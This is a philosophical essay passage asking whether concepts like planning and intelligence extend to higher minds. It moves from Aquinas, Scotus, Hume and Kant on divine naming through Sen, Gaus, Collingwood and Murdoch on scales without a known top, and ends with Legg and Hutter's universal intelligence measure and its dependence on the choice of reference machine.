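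The distinction also works for "it plans". Aquinas says that we use tensed verbs of God because we can express eternity only through things in time, so the present tense of "plans" belongs to our way of naming. Elsewhere in the *Summa* he discusses deliberation. People deliberate because they don't yet know what to do, and if all goes well they end up certain. He says we may ascribe deliberation to God in the sense of that final certainty, but without the inquiry. God therefore has a counterpart to the woman's settled judgement that this layout will shelter her family, but not to her afternoon with the sketches.

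Aquinas distinguishes between moving from one thought to another and working out a conclusion from premises. Humans do both, and God does neither. Angels fall in between: they move from one thought to another, but they see a conclusion in its premises as soon as they consider them. We have some experience of what Aquinas ascribes to angels. A strong chess player, for example, may see at a glance a checkmate that a beginner has to work out move by move. Nothing in our experience resembles a mind that never moves from one thought to another, so we have much less basis for extending the analogy to God.

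We cannot easily tell which features of human planning belong to the perfection and which belong to our way of naming it. Symington, in *The Aristotelian Epistemic Principle and the Problem of Divine Naming in Aquinas*, describes a "Maimonidean problem" that Aquinas inherits. Aquinas holds that knowledge must be related to experience, and it is hard to see how concepts formed in that way can tell us about God. His example of health doesn't remove the problem. We understand "healthy diet" because we know that the diet helps to cause a person's health, but Aquinas denies that "God is good" reports only a causal relation. He says that goodness exists in God in a higher way, which he cannot describe. *Analogy and Naming the Simple God* includes a passage in which he grants that God is not even life or essence of the sort that our intellect can conceive, so what God is remains unknown to us. That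 puts him closer to Maimonides than his criticisms suggest.

### Scotus: one concept raised to the highest degree

Scotus thought that analogy alone was not enough, and that at least some concepts must apply to God and creatures in exactly the same sense. To prevent a quarrel over words, he called a concept univocal if it has enough unity that affirming and denying it of the same thing is a contradiction, and if it can link the two premises of a valid argument. For example, the argument "Whoever is wise knows what is worth pursuing; God is wise; therefore God knows what is worth pursuing" is valid only if "wise" has the same sense in both premises.

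According to Scotus, every inquiry into God's nature already relies on such concepts. We take the notion of wisdom we got from creatures and consider it by itself, without the imperfections wisdom has in them. We then raise this same notion to the highest degree and ascribe it to God. If the notion we ended with were wholly different, nothing we knew about human wisdom would support the claim that God is wise. We would have as much reason to call God a stone, since we could always suppose that "stone" has a special sense that suits him.

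Scotus compares "infinite being" with "intense whiteness". Intensity is a degree of the whiteness itself, not a further property like visibility, so an intense white is still just white. In the same way, infinite wisdom is wisdom in a certain degree, with nothing added that could change what "wisdom" means.

His best-known argument for a shared concept is about certainty and doubt. He states it of "being", using the early Greek philosophers as his illustration. One of them held that fire was the first principle of all things and another that it was water. Each was certain that his principle was a being, and somebody who listened to their quarrel could share that certainty while doubting which being came first. If we then proved to her that fire was not first, she would still be certain that fire is a being. In a later question of the *Ordinatio*, Scotus's main work, one of the opening arguments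 takes the same reasoning to hold for wisdom. In that form it runs as follows:

1. Nobody can be both certain and doubtful about one and the same concept.
2. A person can be certain that a being is wise while doubting whether its wisdom is finite or infinite.
3. So her concept of wisdom is neither the concept of finite wisdom nor that of infinite wisdom.
4. Both of those concepts include it, so it applies in the same sense to finite and infinite minds.

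Henry of Ghent, the theologian Scotus was attacking, had already answered that we have two concepts, one for God and one for creatures, which are so alike that we take them for one. Scotus replied that someone could say the same about "man" as applied to Socrates and to Plato, and then nobody could show that any concept was univocal. He added that we must already tell two concepts apart to notice a likeness between them, so we wouldn't mistake them for one.

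That last reply seems too quick. People also had a single concept of a mother, but once reproductive medicine had separated the roles it covered, they couldn't use it to settle who counted as the mother. Scotus's argument is good evidence that we use a single concept of wisdom before we know what sort of wise being we are dealing with, but it doesn't guarantee that the concept will still apply once we find out.

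The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *John Duns Scotus* counts an argument about where our concepts come from among his most compelling. Scotus agrees with Aquinas that we get our concepts from creatures. An object we perceive can give us a concept of itself and of whatever it includes, Scotus says, but not of something wholly different. He argues that if the concept of wisdom we apply to God were different from the one we apply to creatures, we would have no way to get it.

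Critics have worried, as Maimonides did, that a shared concept makes God and creatures members of one kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scotus* answers that univocity is a claim about language and concepts, and that a single abstract concept can be vague enough to cover radically different things that share no feature. Tonner (2025), in *John Duns Scotus, Franciscan theologian philosopher, a thinker for our times*, still credits the doctrine with reshaping metaphysics. If the encyclopedia is right, though, Scotus and Aquinas agree more than their vocabulary suggests, since Aquinas also denies that God and creatures belong to a common kind.

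Scotus has the better case on the remaining point of dispute, which is inference. Analogical words do support some conclusions. From "this diet is healthy" we can infer that the diet will help people stay well, but not that it has a good pulse, as a healthy person does. We can draw the first conclusion only because we can say how the two senses of "healthy" are related, and "helps to keep people well" has one plain sense. Similarly, someone who calls God wise in an analogical sense and wants to infer something from that has to say what carries over from human wisdom, and whatever she names will be a univocal core.

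Under Scotus's procedure, we find the core of planning by removing its imperfections. Deliberation is one, because a person deliberates only while she doesn't know what to do. Knowing how means serve an end involves no ignorance, so it can stay. Scotus also keeps some order in a mind without time by describing "instants of nature", stages that depend on one another although none happens before another. He says that whoever wills in an orderly way wills the end first and the means for its sake, where "first" refers to dependence. For example, God can will a roof for the sake of shelter without having thought of shelter earlier.

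His procedure assumes we can already tell an imperfection from an essential part. When mathematicians extended exponents, the law of addition determined the value of 2^0. We have no comparable law for deciding whether thinking in sequence is a defect of human planning or part of what planning is, so the extension fails one question in the four-part test, whether it gives a single answer.

### Locke and Hume: enlarging what we find in ourselves

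John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690) describes a simpler way of forming the idea of a higher mind. Locke says we get ideas of knowledge, power, pleasure and duration by observing our own minds, then enlarge each idea and combine them. If we know a few things, we can conceive of knowing twice as many, and we can keep doubling as often as we can add numbers, until we have the idea of knowing everything there is. We can do the same with how well each thing is known, until we have the idea of knowing all of its qualities, causes and consequences.

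This looks like Scotus's raising of degrees, but Locke disagrees with Scotus about which things have degrees that can rise without end. In his chapter *Of Infinity*, he says that "finite" and "infinite" apply primarily to things that have parts and grow when we add more, such as space, duration and number. He uses whiteness to make the opposite point from Scotus's. Joining two patches of the whitest white you know does not produce a whiter white. He therefore thinks we call God's wisdom infinite somewhat figuratively, with the number of its acts or objects in mind.

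We can easily conceive of a better planner by this method. She looks twelve moves ahead where we look three, compares a thousand layouts where we compare four, and overlooks fewer drawbacks. But doubling the number of steps only makes the sequence longer, and we never arrive at a mind that thinks without steps, however often we repeat the doubling.

In his chapter on memory, Locke mentions reports that the mathematician Blaise Pascal forgot nothing he had done, read or thought since he reached the age of reason. Yet even Pascal had his ideas one after another. Locke suggests that angels of various ranks may hold more in view, and that some may have all their past knowledge before them at once, as in a picture. Much human planning goes step by step because we can attend to only a few things at a time. A mind that held more in view would need fewer steps. We can therefore form the idea of planning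 in very few steps, or even one, by imagining an increase in something we understand, the number of things a mind can attend to at once.

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that every idea copies some earlier experience, and he used God as the hardest case. He wrote that we get our idea of an infinitely intelligent, wise and good being by reflecting on our own minds and "augmenting, without limit" the wisdom and goodness we find there. On this account, "a wiser being" has meaning for us because we are already acquainted with wisdom. But if a higher mind worked in some way we have never experienced, we could not form an idea of it by augmenting what we know.

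### Is a mind without successive thoughts a mind?

In Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779, three characters argue about whether God's mind resembles ours. Demea, the most orthodox, says it cannot. He argues that a human soul is made up of many faculties, passions and ideas, and that the ideas keep changing their arrangement, while God sees past, present and future in one act and never forms a new judgement.

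Cleanthes, who believes that God's mind is like a human mind, replies that such a being would have no thought, reason, will or love, and so "is no mind at all". Calling it a mind, he says, is like talking of a number that isn't composed of anything. He accepts that God may have attributes we can't comprehend, but not attributes incompatible with the intelligent nature that makes God a mind. In his view, people who describe God as Demea does are atheists without knowing it.

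Cleanthes's rule is sensible. It in effect requires "intelligence" to keep some core meaning when applied to God. He also sees that the word tells us little without that shared meaning. If God's intelligence has nothing in common with ours, he asks, how does the believer differ from a sceptic who says that the cause of the world is unknown?

But he doesn't separate two conditions, that thoughts must be distinct and that they must be successive. A mind might have many distinct thoughts at once, like Locke's angels with their picture. Such a mind would grasp that the builders of the house have to lay the foundations before they raise the walls, but it wouldn't have to think through the steps in turn, much as a printed timetable shows the order of the trains all at once. It would also be planning if its choice of layout depended on its aim, so that it would have chosen differently had it wanted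 a barn. Scotus described this kind of dependence, which doesn't require time to pass.

The American philosopher William Alston defended a similar view in *Functionalism and Theological Language* (1985). He argued that we can define mental terms by the role a state plays, such as the way beliefs and desires together guide action, and leave open what the state is like in itself. God and humans might then have purposes in the same sense of the word, even if their minds were otherwise completely different.

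Losing distinctness is a more serious problem. A plan needs at least an end and some means, and the planner must not confuse them. If God's thoughts are not distinct from one another, it is unclear what it would mean to say that God wills the walls for the sake of the shelter. Aquinas would place the variety in what God knows and deny it only of the act by which he knows it. That reply may be coherent, but it requires a much greater change in the meaning of "plan" than timelessness does. Cleanthes's charge is hardest to answer here.

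Philo, the sceptic of the dialogue, argues that we have no reason to suppose God has a plan made of distinct ideas, as an architect has of a house, because the order among those ideas would need explaining as much as the order of the world does. We know of ideas that fall into order without any known cause, but we know of many more cases in which matter does so, such as the growth of animals and plants. This argument removes much of the reason for believing that God plans, but it doesn't change what "God plans" means.

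### Kant: the same relation to an unknown thing

Immanuel Kant had read Hume's *Dialogues* when he wrote his *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783), and in sections 57 to 59 he tried to find a position between those of Cleanthes and Demea. He agreed that our only concept of understanding is of one like ours, which receives its material through the senses and brings it under rules. If we take away the senses to get a pure understanding, we are left with a form of thinking that has nothing to think about.

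Kant therefore proposed to speak only of relations. He used "analogy" to mean a perfect likeness between two relations, even if the things related are quite unlike, rather than the usual sense of an imperfect likeness between two things. We may say that the world stands to something unknown as a watch stands to its maker or a regiment to its commander. In a footnote, he adds that the welfare of humanity stands to an unknown in God as the welfare of children stands to their parents' love. We call this unknown "love", although it need not resemble any human feeling.

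In arithmetic, such a proportion gives us the missing term. If 2 is to 4 as 3 is to x, then x is 6. Kant pointed out in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that philosophical analogies are weaker, because we can learn from them only how the missing term is related to the others, not what it is.

On this reading, "it plans" can still apply to a mind whose thoughts do not occur in sequence, because it no longer describes the inside of the mind. It means that the results are related to their cause as a house is related to its architect. Kant keeps more than Maimonides does, because the relation has the same sense in both cases and we can reason from it. But we still need evidence that this relation holds. Philo could say that the world is related to its cause as an oak is to an acorn, and Kant's proportion gives no reason to prefer the architect. Kant accepted that limit, and claimed only that we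 have to think of the world as if it came from a supreme understanding. We would be better placed with a higher mind whose actions we could observe, because we could check whether its results changed when its aims or circumstances did, as an architect's drawings change with the client's needs.

In section 77 of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant contrasts human understanding with an intuitive understanding. Ours is discursive, meaning that it works through general concepts. The concept "tree" includes what trees have in common but doesn't determine how tall the next one will be, so we have to look. An intuitive understanding would start from a whole and grasp every part as determined by it. Kant claims that the idea of such a mind contains no contradiction and that we arrive at it by noticing what is peculiar about our own, but he doesn't claim that any such mind exists. The idea is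 therefore largely negative. Whether such a mind would have concepts that no human could form is a separate question.

The word "plans" is harder to apply to the intuitive understanding Kant imagines than to a timeless mind. When we meet something whose parts seem to exist for the sake of the whole, such as a living body, we can make sense of it only by supposing that an idea of the whole came first and guided the making of the parts. Kant traces this to our discursive understanding, which otherwise has to build wholes out of parts. An intuitive understanding would see the parts in the whole directly, so it would not have to think in terms of a plan.

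Kant adds in section 76 that such a mind would not distinguish what is possible from what is actual, because everything it knew would exist. The woman with her sketches compares houses that have not been built and may never be. Aquinas and Scotus can attribute this feature of planning to God, since both hold that he knows possible things he never makes. Kant's intuitive understanding has no unrealized options to compare, so if we said that it planned, we could only mean that its results look planned to us.

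## Can a scale guide judgement when nobody knows its top?

Maimonides, Aquinas and Scotus started from the top of the scale of minds, with a mind they believed to be perfect. We can also start from the bottom, by ordering the minds we know and asking what we can infer from that order about minds above them. Such an ordering is an ascending scale, which has known lower levels but no known top.

An ascending scale would be useless if ranking two minds meant finding out which was closer to the best possible mind, because nobody knows what that mind would be like or whether there could be one.

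### Comparing two mountains

The economist Amartya Sen rejected that way of ranking in a debate about justice. Many political philosophers, most famously John Rawls, begin by describing a perfectly just society. In *The Idea of Justice*, a 2008 lecture that shares its title with his 2009 book, Sen replied that we don't need this description to compare two imperfect societies. To find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley, we have to measure those two mountains, and knowing that Everest is the highest in the world doesn't help.

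One of his examples is the United States, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance at the time. We can compare it with a country that has solved this problem but still has all the others. The second country is clearly better, even though neither is perfectly just.

Sen adds that a description of perfect justice wouldn't be enough to rank imperfect societies either. One society may restrict liberty while another distributes income unfairly, and we can't learn from the description how to weigh these faults against each other. We therefore can't use it to judge which society is closer to perfect justice. The same problem arises with minds. If one mind remembers everything but reasons badly, and another reasons well but forgets a lot, we couldn't judge which was closer to perfect even if we had a full description of a perfect mind.

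Sen also denies that a series of sound comparisons must eventually identify a best case. It must if there are finitely many cases, we can compare any two of them, and the comparisons are consistent, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Otherwise, there may be no best case. For example, we can compare any two whole numbers, but there is no largest one. He also allows for partial orderings, in which we can rank some pairs and not others. This matters for minds because there may be no single ordering of all of them.

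A review of Sen's book in La Vie des idées points out that the mountains make comparison look too easy. Everybody agrees that height makes one mountain taller than another, but people disagree about whether to judge a society by its liberty, its collective happiness or something else. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it shows only that we need a standard to compare two things. We can have a standard without knowing which case would rank highest by it, as surveyors did with height long before anyone had measured Everest.

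### Uneven ground

The philosopher John Simmons, who defends Rawls's approach, made a different objection in 2010. Carroll (2016), in *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View*, quotes his argument that it matters conclusively which of two smaller peaks is higher only if both lie on equally feasible paths to the highest one. A climber who always walks uphill will stop at the top of the first hill she comes to. This is a local optimum, where every small step leads down even though there is higher ground elsewhere.

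This can't happen on a mountain like Fuji, which has a single peak. Carroll argues that such landscapes are rare, and cites a calculation by the social scientist Scott Page about 14 houses, ranked from worst to best. The houses can be arranged in a row in 14 · 13 · … · 1 = 87,178,291,200 ways. For a single peak, the worst house must go at one end of the row, since otherwise the ground would rise on both sides of it. The next worst must go at one end of the remaining places, and so on. This leaves two choices for each house except the best, which takes the last place, so 2^13 = 8,192 arrangements have a single peak, or about one in 10.6 million.

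The calculation exaggerates the problem because it treats every arrangement as equally likely. Neighbouring places on a real hillside usually have similar heights, and similar societies may be about equally just. The political philosopher Gaus (2018) uses a model from biology to explain when we should expect rough ground. If each of an organism's genes affects its fitness separately, changing one gene usually changes the total only a little. If every gene affects how all the others work, changing one can change the effects of all the rest, so two nearly identical organisms may differ greatly in fitness.

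Gaus thinks social institutions interact in this way. He imagines a society that makes four kinds of decision, about public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs, and can leave each to a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote. There are 3^4 = 81 combinations. Suppose the present one scores 50 for justice and the ideal, in which people vote on everything except private goods, scores 100. Letting people vote on public goods would bring the society closer to the ideal, but it might lower the score to 40, because the rich could control the vote. Letting bureaucrats set incomes would move it further from the ideal but might raise the score to 60. Gaus calls this dilemma, between making society more just now and moving it towards the ideal, "The Choice".

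The same dilemma can arise in learning. A student who memorises model answers may do better in next month's exam than one who struggles with unfamiliar problems, but be further from becoming a good mathematician.

Simmons concludes that we should work out what the ideal is before choosing a route to it. He may be right that we need to know this to plan a route, but Gaus's argument also counts against him, because we can't be confident that the ideal deserves its score of 100 when nobody has ever lived under that combination of institutions. Gaus expects that we would drastically re-evaluate the ideal as we got closer to it. The problem is worse with minds, since nobody can describe the ideal mind even in outline.

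Sen's main point still holds, because a score of 60 is better than one of 50 wherever the ideal lies. Gaus's own example depends on such comparisons. But the better society isn't necessarily closer to the best one. Carroll reads Sen as assuming a single-peaked landscape, on which repeated improvement must reach the top, but Sen says in his lecture that this doesn't follow in general. The objection is serious for anyone who tries to build better minds by small improvements, because each version could be better than the last until no small change helps, even though better minds are possible. It doesn't affect somebody who only wants to know which of two minds is more intelligent.

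### Differences of degree and kind

Sen's comparison still needs a standard, and height is an unusually simple one because it is the same thing at the foot of a mountain as at the summit. But the Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued in *An essay on philosophical method* (1933) that many of the concepts philosophers study have higher levels that differ from the lower ones in kind as well as in degree. He called such an ordering a "scale of forms".

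On Collingwood's scale of forms, the quality that increases is the one the concept names, so a higher form of knowledge is more fully knowledge than a lower one. Water is different. As we heat it, its temperature changes by degrees and it changes in kind, from ice to liquid to steam, but steam is not more truly water than ice is. A higher form on Collingwood's scale achieves what the lower one achieved only in part, and keeps whatever was right in the lower one. Comparing the two shows us what the lower form lacked.

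Collingwood, who was also a historian of Roman Britain, gives an example in his later account of historical research. Some historians copy what earlier authorities wrote, others check whether those authorities were telling the truth, and others treat every statement, even a false one, as evidence of something. Given a forged charter, the first kind will repeat it, the second will reject it, and the third will ask who forged it and what they hoped to gain. Goldstein (1990), in *The Idea of History as a Scale of Forms*, argues that Collingwood's concept of history is open because each advance in historical practice changes the character of the discipline, so a change of degree leads to a change in kind.

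We can describe familiar levels of intelligence in the same way. A dog may open a latch by pawing at the door until something works. A person can look at the latch and work out how it opens before she touches it, so she avoids most of the failed attempts. She can also notice that she often reaches wrong answers by working things out her usual way, and look for a better way. Each later ability makes up for a weakness in the one before it, and she can still use trial and error when she has no better idea.

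If each level differs in kind from the last, why do they all fall under one concept? Collingwood answers that the levels overlap, since the higher one keeps what was sound in the lower. This is close to requiring that a concept keep its core content when we extend it. But we can too easily read the connection into the past. A monk who copied a chronicle may have wanted to glorify his abbey, in which case a critical historian was doing something different, rather than succeeding where he had failed. To show that two levels belong to one scale, we need evidence of a shared aim. The best evidence is that somebody at the lower level, once shown the higher, can recognise it as a better way of doing what she was already trying to do.

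Collingwood did not think such a scale needs a known top. He held that every point we reach on it is a culmination, because the highest form we know includes what we have learned from the others and is the fullest version of the concept we can yet conceive. Christopher Fear argues that Collingwood identified a "highest" form of history, a kind of scientific inquiry, but on Collingwood's own account this can only mean the highest form so far.

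### Learning to see what is better

*The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), by the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, describes how a person comes to see higher standards. Someone who studies painting seriously begins to notice degrees of excellence. Pictures that used to impress her now look careless, and she comes to think that few are very good and none is perfect. She has never seen a perfect painting and couldn't describe one, but she has a growing sense of direction. She may want to paint like Piero della Francesca, while knowing that even he fell short of perfection and that she will have to paint in her own way. Murdoch thought we can learn to see that one thing is better than another it superficially resembles, without having the idea of perfection "taped", or fully understood.

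Murdoch's view depends on an unusual account of concepts. Mac Cumhaill explains in *Getting the measure of Murdoch's Good* that Murdoch was opposing philosophers who held that concepts have a public structure and that grasping one is a skill. On their view, a person who can apply the word "courage" correctly has finished learning what courage is. Murdoch replied that our idea of courage at forty differs from the one we had at twenty. Someone whose understanding deepens this way hasn't given the word a new meaning, and she can explain to a twenty-year-old what she now sees. Our idea of intelligence could deepen similarly as we come to know more kinds of mind.

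A change of standards might also be only a change of taste. The student of painting may just have adopted her teachers' prejudices. Murdoch had reason to worry about this, since she thought the mind was naturally selfish and prone to comforting illusions. Gomes (2026), in *Iris Murdoch on God and Good*, notes that Murdoch took this picture from Freud and presented it as a secular version of original sin. Her remedy, patient attention to the thing itself, is sensible, but a painter who follows it has no independent way to check that it has worked. Mathematics is a better test, because a mathematician who thinks she has found a deeper way to understand something can often use it to prove new results.

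### Three readers of one proof

Suppose a student, a good mathematician and a great one all study the classic proof that √2 is not a fraction:

1. Suppose that √2 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Squaring both sides gives a² = 2b², so a² is even.
3. The square of an odd number is odd, so a must be even. Call it 2c.
4. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b must be even too.
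5. So a and b have the common factor 2, which contradicts the first step.

The student checks that each step follows from the ones before. She judges the proof by its validity, and it passes.

The good mathematician checks this too, but also wants to know why the proof works. He notices that it depends on the fact that if 2 divides a², then 2 divides a. The same is true of any prime number, so √3, √5 and √7 are not fractions either. It is not true of 4, which divides 6² = 36 but not 6, so the proof doesn't apply to √4, which is 2. He is judging the proof by its generality and by how well it explains the result. The student may not have thought of either criterion, but once he shows her what happens with 4, she can see that he has answered a question about her own proof.

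The great mathematician asks whether the inference is sound in other number systems. One such system consists of the numbers m + n√−5, where m and n are whole numbers. In this system 2 still has no smaller factors, but it doesn't behave like a prime, because it divides the square of 1 + √−5 without dividing 1 + √−5 itself: (1 + √−5)² = −4 + 2√−5 = 2(−2 + √−5).

In 1871 Richard Dedekind, building on work by Ernst Kummer, published a theory that accounts for such failures. He introduced new objects, called ideals, that act as the missing factors. In this system 2 is the square of an ideal, and 1 + √−5 has that ideal as a factor only once. The square of 1 + √−5 has it twice, so that square is divisible by 2. Dedekind developed his theory while working on problems other than √2, but it explains the step that the student had only checked. It also solves many problems unrelated to square roots.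 This adds another criterion, fruitfulness, which is how much else an idea helps us understand.

The three readers fit Collingwood's description well. The great mathematician checks faster than the student and also asks different questions, but her work would still be worthless if its steps were invalid. A marker who looked only for errors would give all three readers full marks.

Some of these criteria cannot guide us beyond the best proof we have. Validity is one, because a proof whose every step is valid cannot be made more valid. Brevity allows more improvement, but only down to the shortest possible proof in a given formal system. Generality, explanation and fruitfulness have no known limit, and they did guide mathematicians beyond Dedekind's work when Emmy Noether, in the 1920s, extended the theory of ideals to systems whose members need not be numbers.

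### Direction without a destination

A mathematician of Dedekind's time could have described what would count as a further advance. It would keep the results already proved, cover more cases, explain why the old methods worked where they did, and help with problems that nobody had connected with it. She could have used these criteria to recognise Noether's work as an advance once she had studied it, but not to work out beforehand what it would contain. Someone can understand the phrase "a more general theory of ideals", like "a cure for malaria", without having any idea how to produce one.

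The scale from the dog to the person gives us some idea of what to look for in a mind above ours. Such a mind might find good methods where we find none, notice errors in its own reasoning that we would miss in ours, and show us why our methods work only within certain limits. If it did these things, we would have good reason to call it more intelligent in a sense we already understand, even though we still wouldn't know what its methods were.

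We also can't infer from a scale that it has another level. There can be degrees of excellence without a highest one, although Murdoch sometimes writes as if seeing such degrees leads us to the idea of perfection. Similarly, we can count upwards for ever without approaching a last number. A series can also keep rising without getting very far. Each number in the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on is larger than the one before, but none reaches 1. Somebody who knew only that each number was larger than the last couldn't tell whether the series had a ceiling.

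A scale may also end. A child learning noughts and crosses learns which moves are better, sees why her old games went wrong, and has as clear a sense of direction as any student of mathematics. Before long she stops making mistakes, and then no opponent can beat her, however intelligent.

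## Can all minds be ranked on one scale?

A person beats a dog at most mental tasks, but a dog can follow a trail by scent and a person can't. To put all minds on one scale, we need a rule that turns success and failure at many different tasks into a single number. Legg and Hutter proposed one. They took their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as

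Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent whose intelligence we want to measure.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. Each time the agent acts, it receives an observation and a reward, which is a number.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
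- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment a computer program can describe.
- Υ(π) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter give every agent rewards in place of goals, just as experimenters guide a rat with food because they cannot explain a task to it.

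The formula needs weights because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose the weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If a question on an intelligence test is what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. An intelligent person prefers the simpler pattern, and Legg and Hutter wanted agents that do the same to score well on average.

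*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging an agent by its performance in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to justify giving simpler environments more weight. There is good reason to doubt that justification. Doctors should consider the simple diagnosis first, but we don't judge them mainly on their simple cases. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, yet under this weighting an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest.

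The formula doesn't use humans as a standard. Legg and Hutter use it to rank some simple agents, starting with one that acts at random. An agent that records which actions have paid off scores higher, and one that also remembers the previous step scores higher still. Deep Blue ranks below the simplest of these learners because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would rank, but they suggest that the human score may not be very high compared with that of some learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

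The highest possible score on the scale belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It then works through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could run AIXI on a computer, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Even AIXI scores less than 1, because in some environments the reward is 0 whatever the agent does.

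In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter prove that agents a computer could run can come as close to AIXI's score as we like but never equal it, just as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on approaches 1 without reaching it. Other proposals grade agents by ordinals, numbers that continue past every finite number and have no largest member. An agent can come close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's early actions in a huge lookup table, since later rewards count for very little. Chollet would say that such a table has skill without intelligence, and its high score under the formula is a strong example of his point.

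### How the choice of programming language changes the ranking

A program's length depends on the language we write it in. A card game, for example, can take far fewer lines to describe in a language with a built-in command for shuffling cards than in one without it. Legg and Hutter therefore have to pick a reference machine, which amounts to picking a programming language, before K(μ) has a definite value.

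A small example shows why this choice matters. Suppose there are only three environments, a guessing game, a maze and a card game, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits. Their weights are then 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. Agent A earns 0.5 in the guessing game and 1 in each of the others, so its score is 0.5/4 + 1/16 + 1/64, or about 0.203. Agent B does well only in the guessing game, but it still comes out ahead:

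| Agent | Guessing game | Maze | Card game | Score | Score after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.203 | 0.320 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.216 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.303 | 0.327 |

B beats A because the guessing game carries about 76% of the total weight. The last column uses a language in which the card game takes 2 bits and the guessing game takes 6. A now beats B by more than four to one, although neither agent has changed.

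Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen. They note that changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But each bit halves or doubles a weight, so the swap in the example, which changes no complexity by more than 4 bits, can change a weight by a factor of 16. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine was simple.

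Eight years later, Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be. In one construction, they describe an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and a reward of 1 forever if it is any other. They then choose a language in which this environment's program is short enough to give it, say, 99% of the total weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. They also prove that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of language brings its score as close to the maximum as we like.

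Leike and Hutter agree that the languages in their examples are unnatural, but they found no satisfactory way to define a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to pick out the most natural machines by how long a program each one needs to imitate the others, but the calculation had no solution. We could accept only languages that translate easily into a standard one, but we would still have to choose the standard. A language also doesn't have to be very strange to give one environment 99% of the weight. It only has to make the programs for the others about 7 bits longer, which divides their weight by 2^7, or 128. Legg and Hutter may still be right that sensible languages would rank many pairs of agents the same way, but they haven't proved it.

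*Intelligence via ultrafilters* proposes a way to compare agents without these weights. It uses an ultrafilter to determine which sets of environments are decisive, as the theory of numerosities does for sets of positions. But someone has to choose the ultrafilter, and that choice can be as arbitrary as the choice of language.

### Dominance

Agent C leads in both columns of scores because it dominates both A and B. C dominates A, for example, since it does at least as well in every environment and better in the guessing game. If we subtract A's score from C's under any set of weights, each environment contributes zero or a positive amount, so C scores higher than A as long as the guessing game has some weight.

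The converse also holds. If neither of two agents dominates the other and their results differ, each does better than the other in some environment. We can put either one ahead by giving enough weight to an environment where it does better. Dominance therefore gives exactly the rankings that don't depend on the weights.

However, Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program can describe. Suppose C dominated A. The two agents must act differently in at least one situation, since otherwise they would always earn the same reward. We can then describe an environment that brings both agents to that situation, and from then on gives a reward of 1 to any agent that acts as A does and 0 to any other. A beats C there, so C doesn't dominate A. Excluding complicated environments wouldn't help much, because the proof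 works with quite simple ones.

But we wouldn't accept these environments as tests of intelligence. An exam that gives full marks to anyone who answers as Bob does only tests similarity to Bob. The proof shows that we have to decide which tasks count before we can say that one mind dominates another, though we don't have to decide how much each task counts. Chollet similarly said that any measurement of intelligence needs a stated scope.

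### The case against the ladder

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think it is a mistake to rank all minds on a single scale. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. To turn this capacity into a single number, we would have to sort all possible tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, measure performance on each, and choose a way of combining the results. We might, for example, want a rule that brilliance elsewhere can't offset severe incompetence at an important task. One set of choices might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another set, about equally plausible, would give it a very different number.

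Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Chollet that human thought is specialised, but unlike him, they don't use humans as the standard. Humans find language easy and abstract logic hard, so a test based on what humans do well favours minds like ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect artificial intelligence to be "strange", meaning that it will combine abilities and weaknesses in ways we don't expect from people.

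Susan Schneider describes what she calls "savant" systems, which far exceed humans at some things and fall well short of them at others. Her examples include early versions of ChatGPT, which outdid people in several ways but had trouble with simple counting. To match a normal person on every ordinary task, such a system would need to lose some abilities as well as gain others. Schneider warns that anyone who waits for a machine to behave just like a person before concluding that superintelligence is near may wait too long.

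Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main argument is sound, and Leike and Hutter strengthen it by proving that Legg and Hutter's measure, which was an attempt to find neutral weights, depends on an arbitrary choice. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also rank minds when they write that chess programs are narrow compared with us "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", and they are right to do so. Although no single set of weights is correct, all the reasonable sets can rank a particular pair of minds in the same order.

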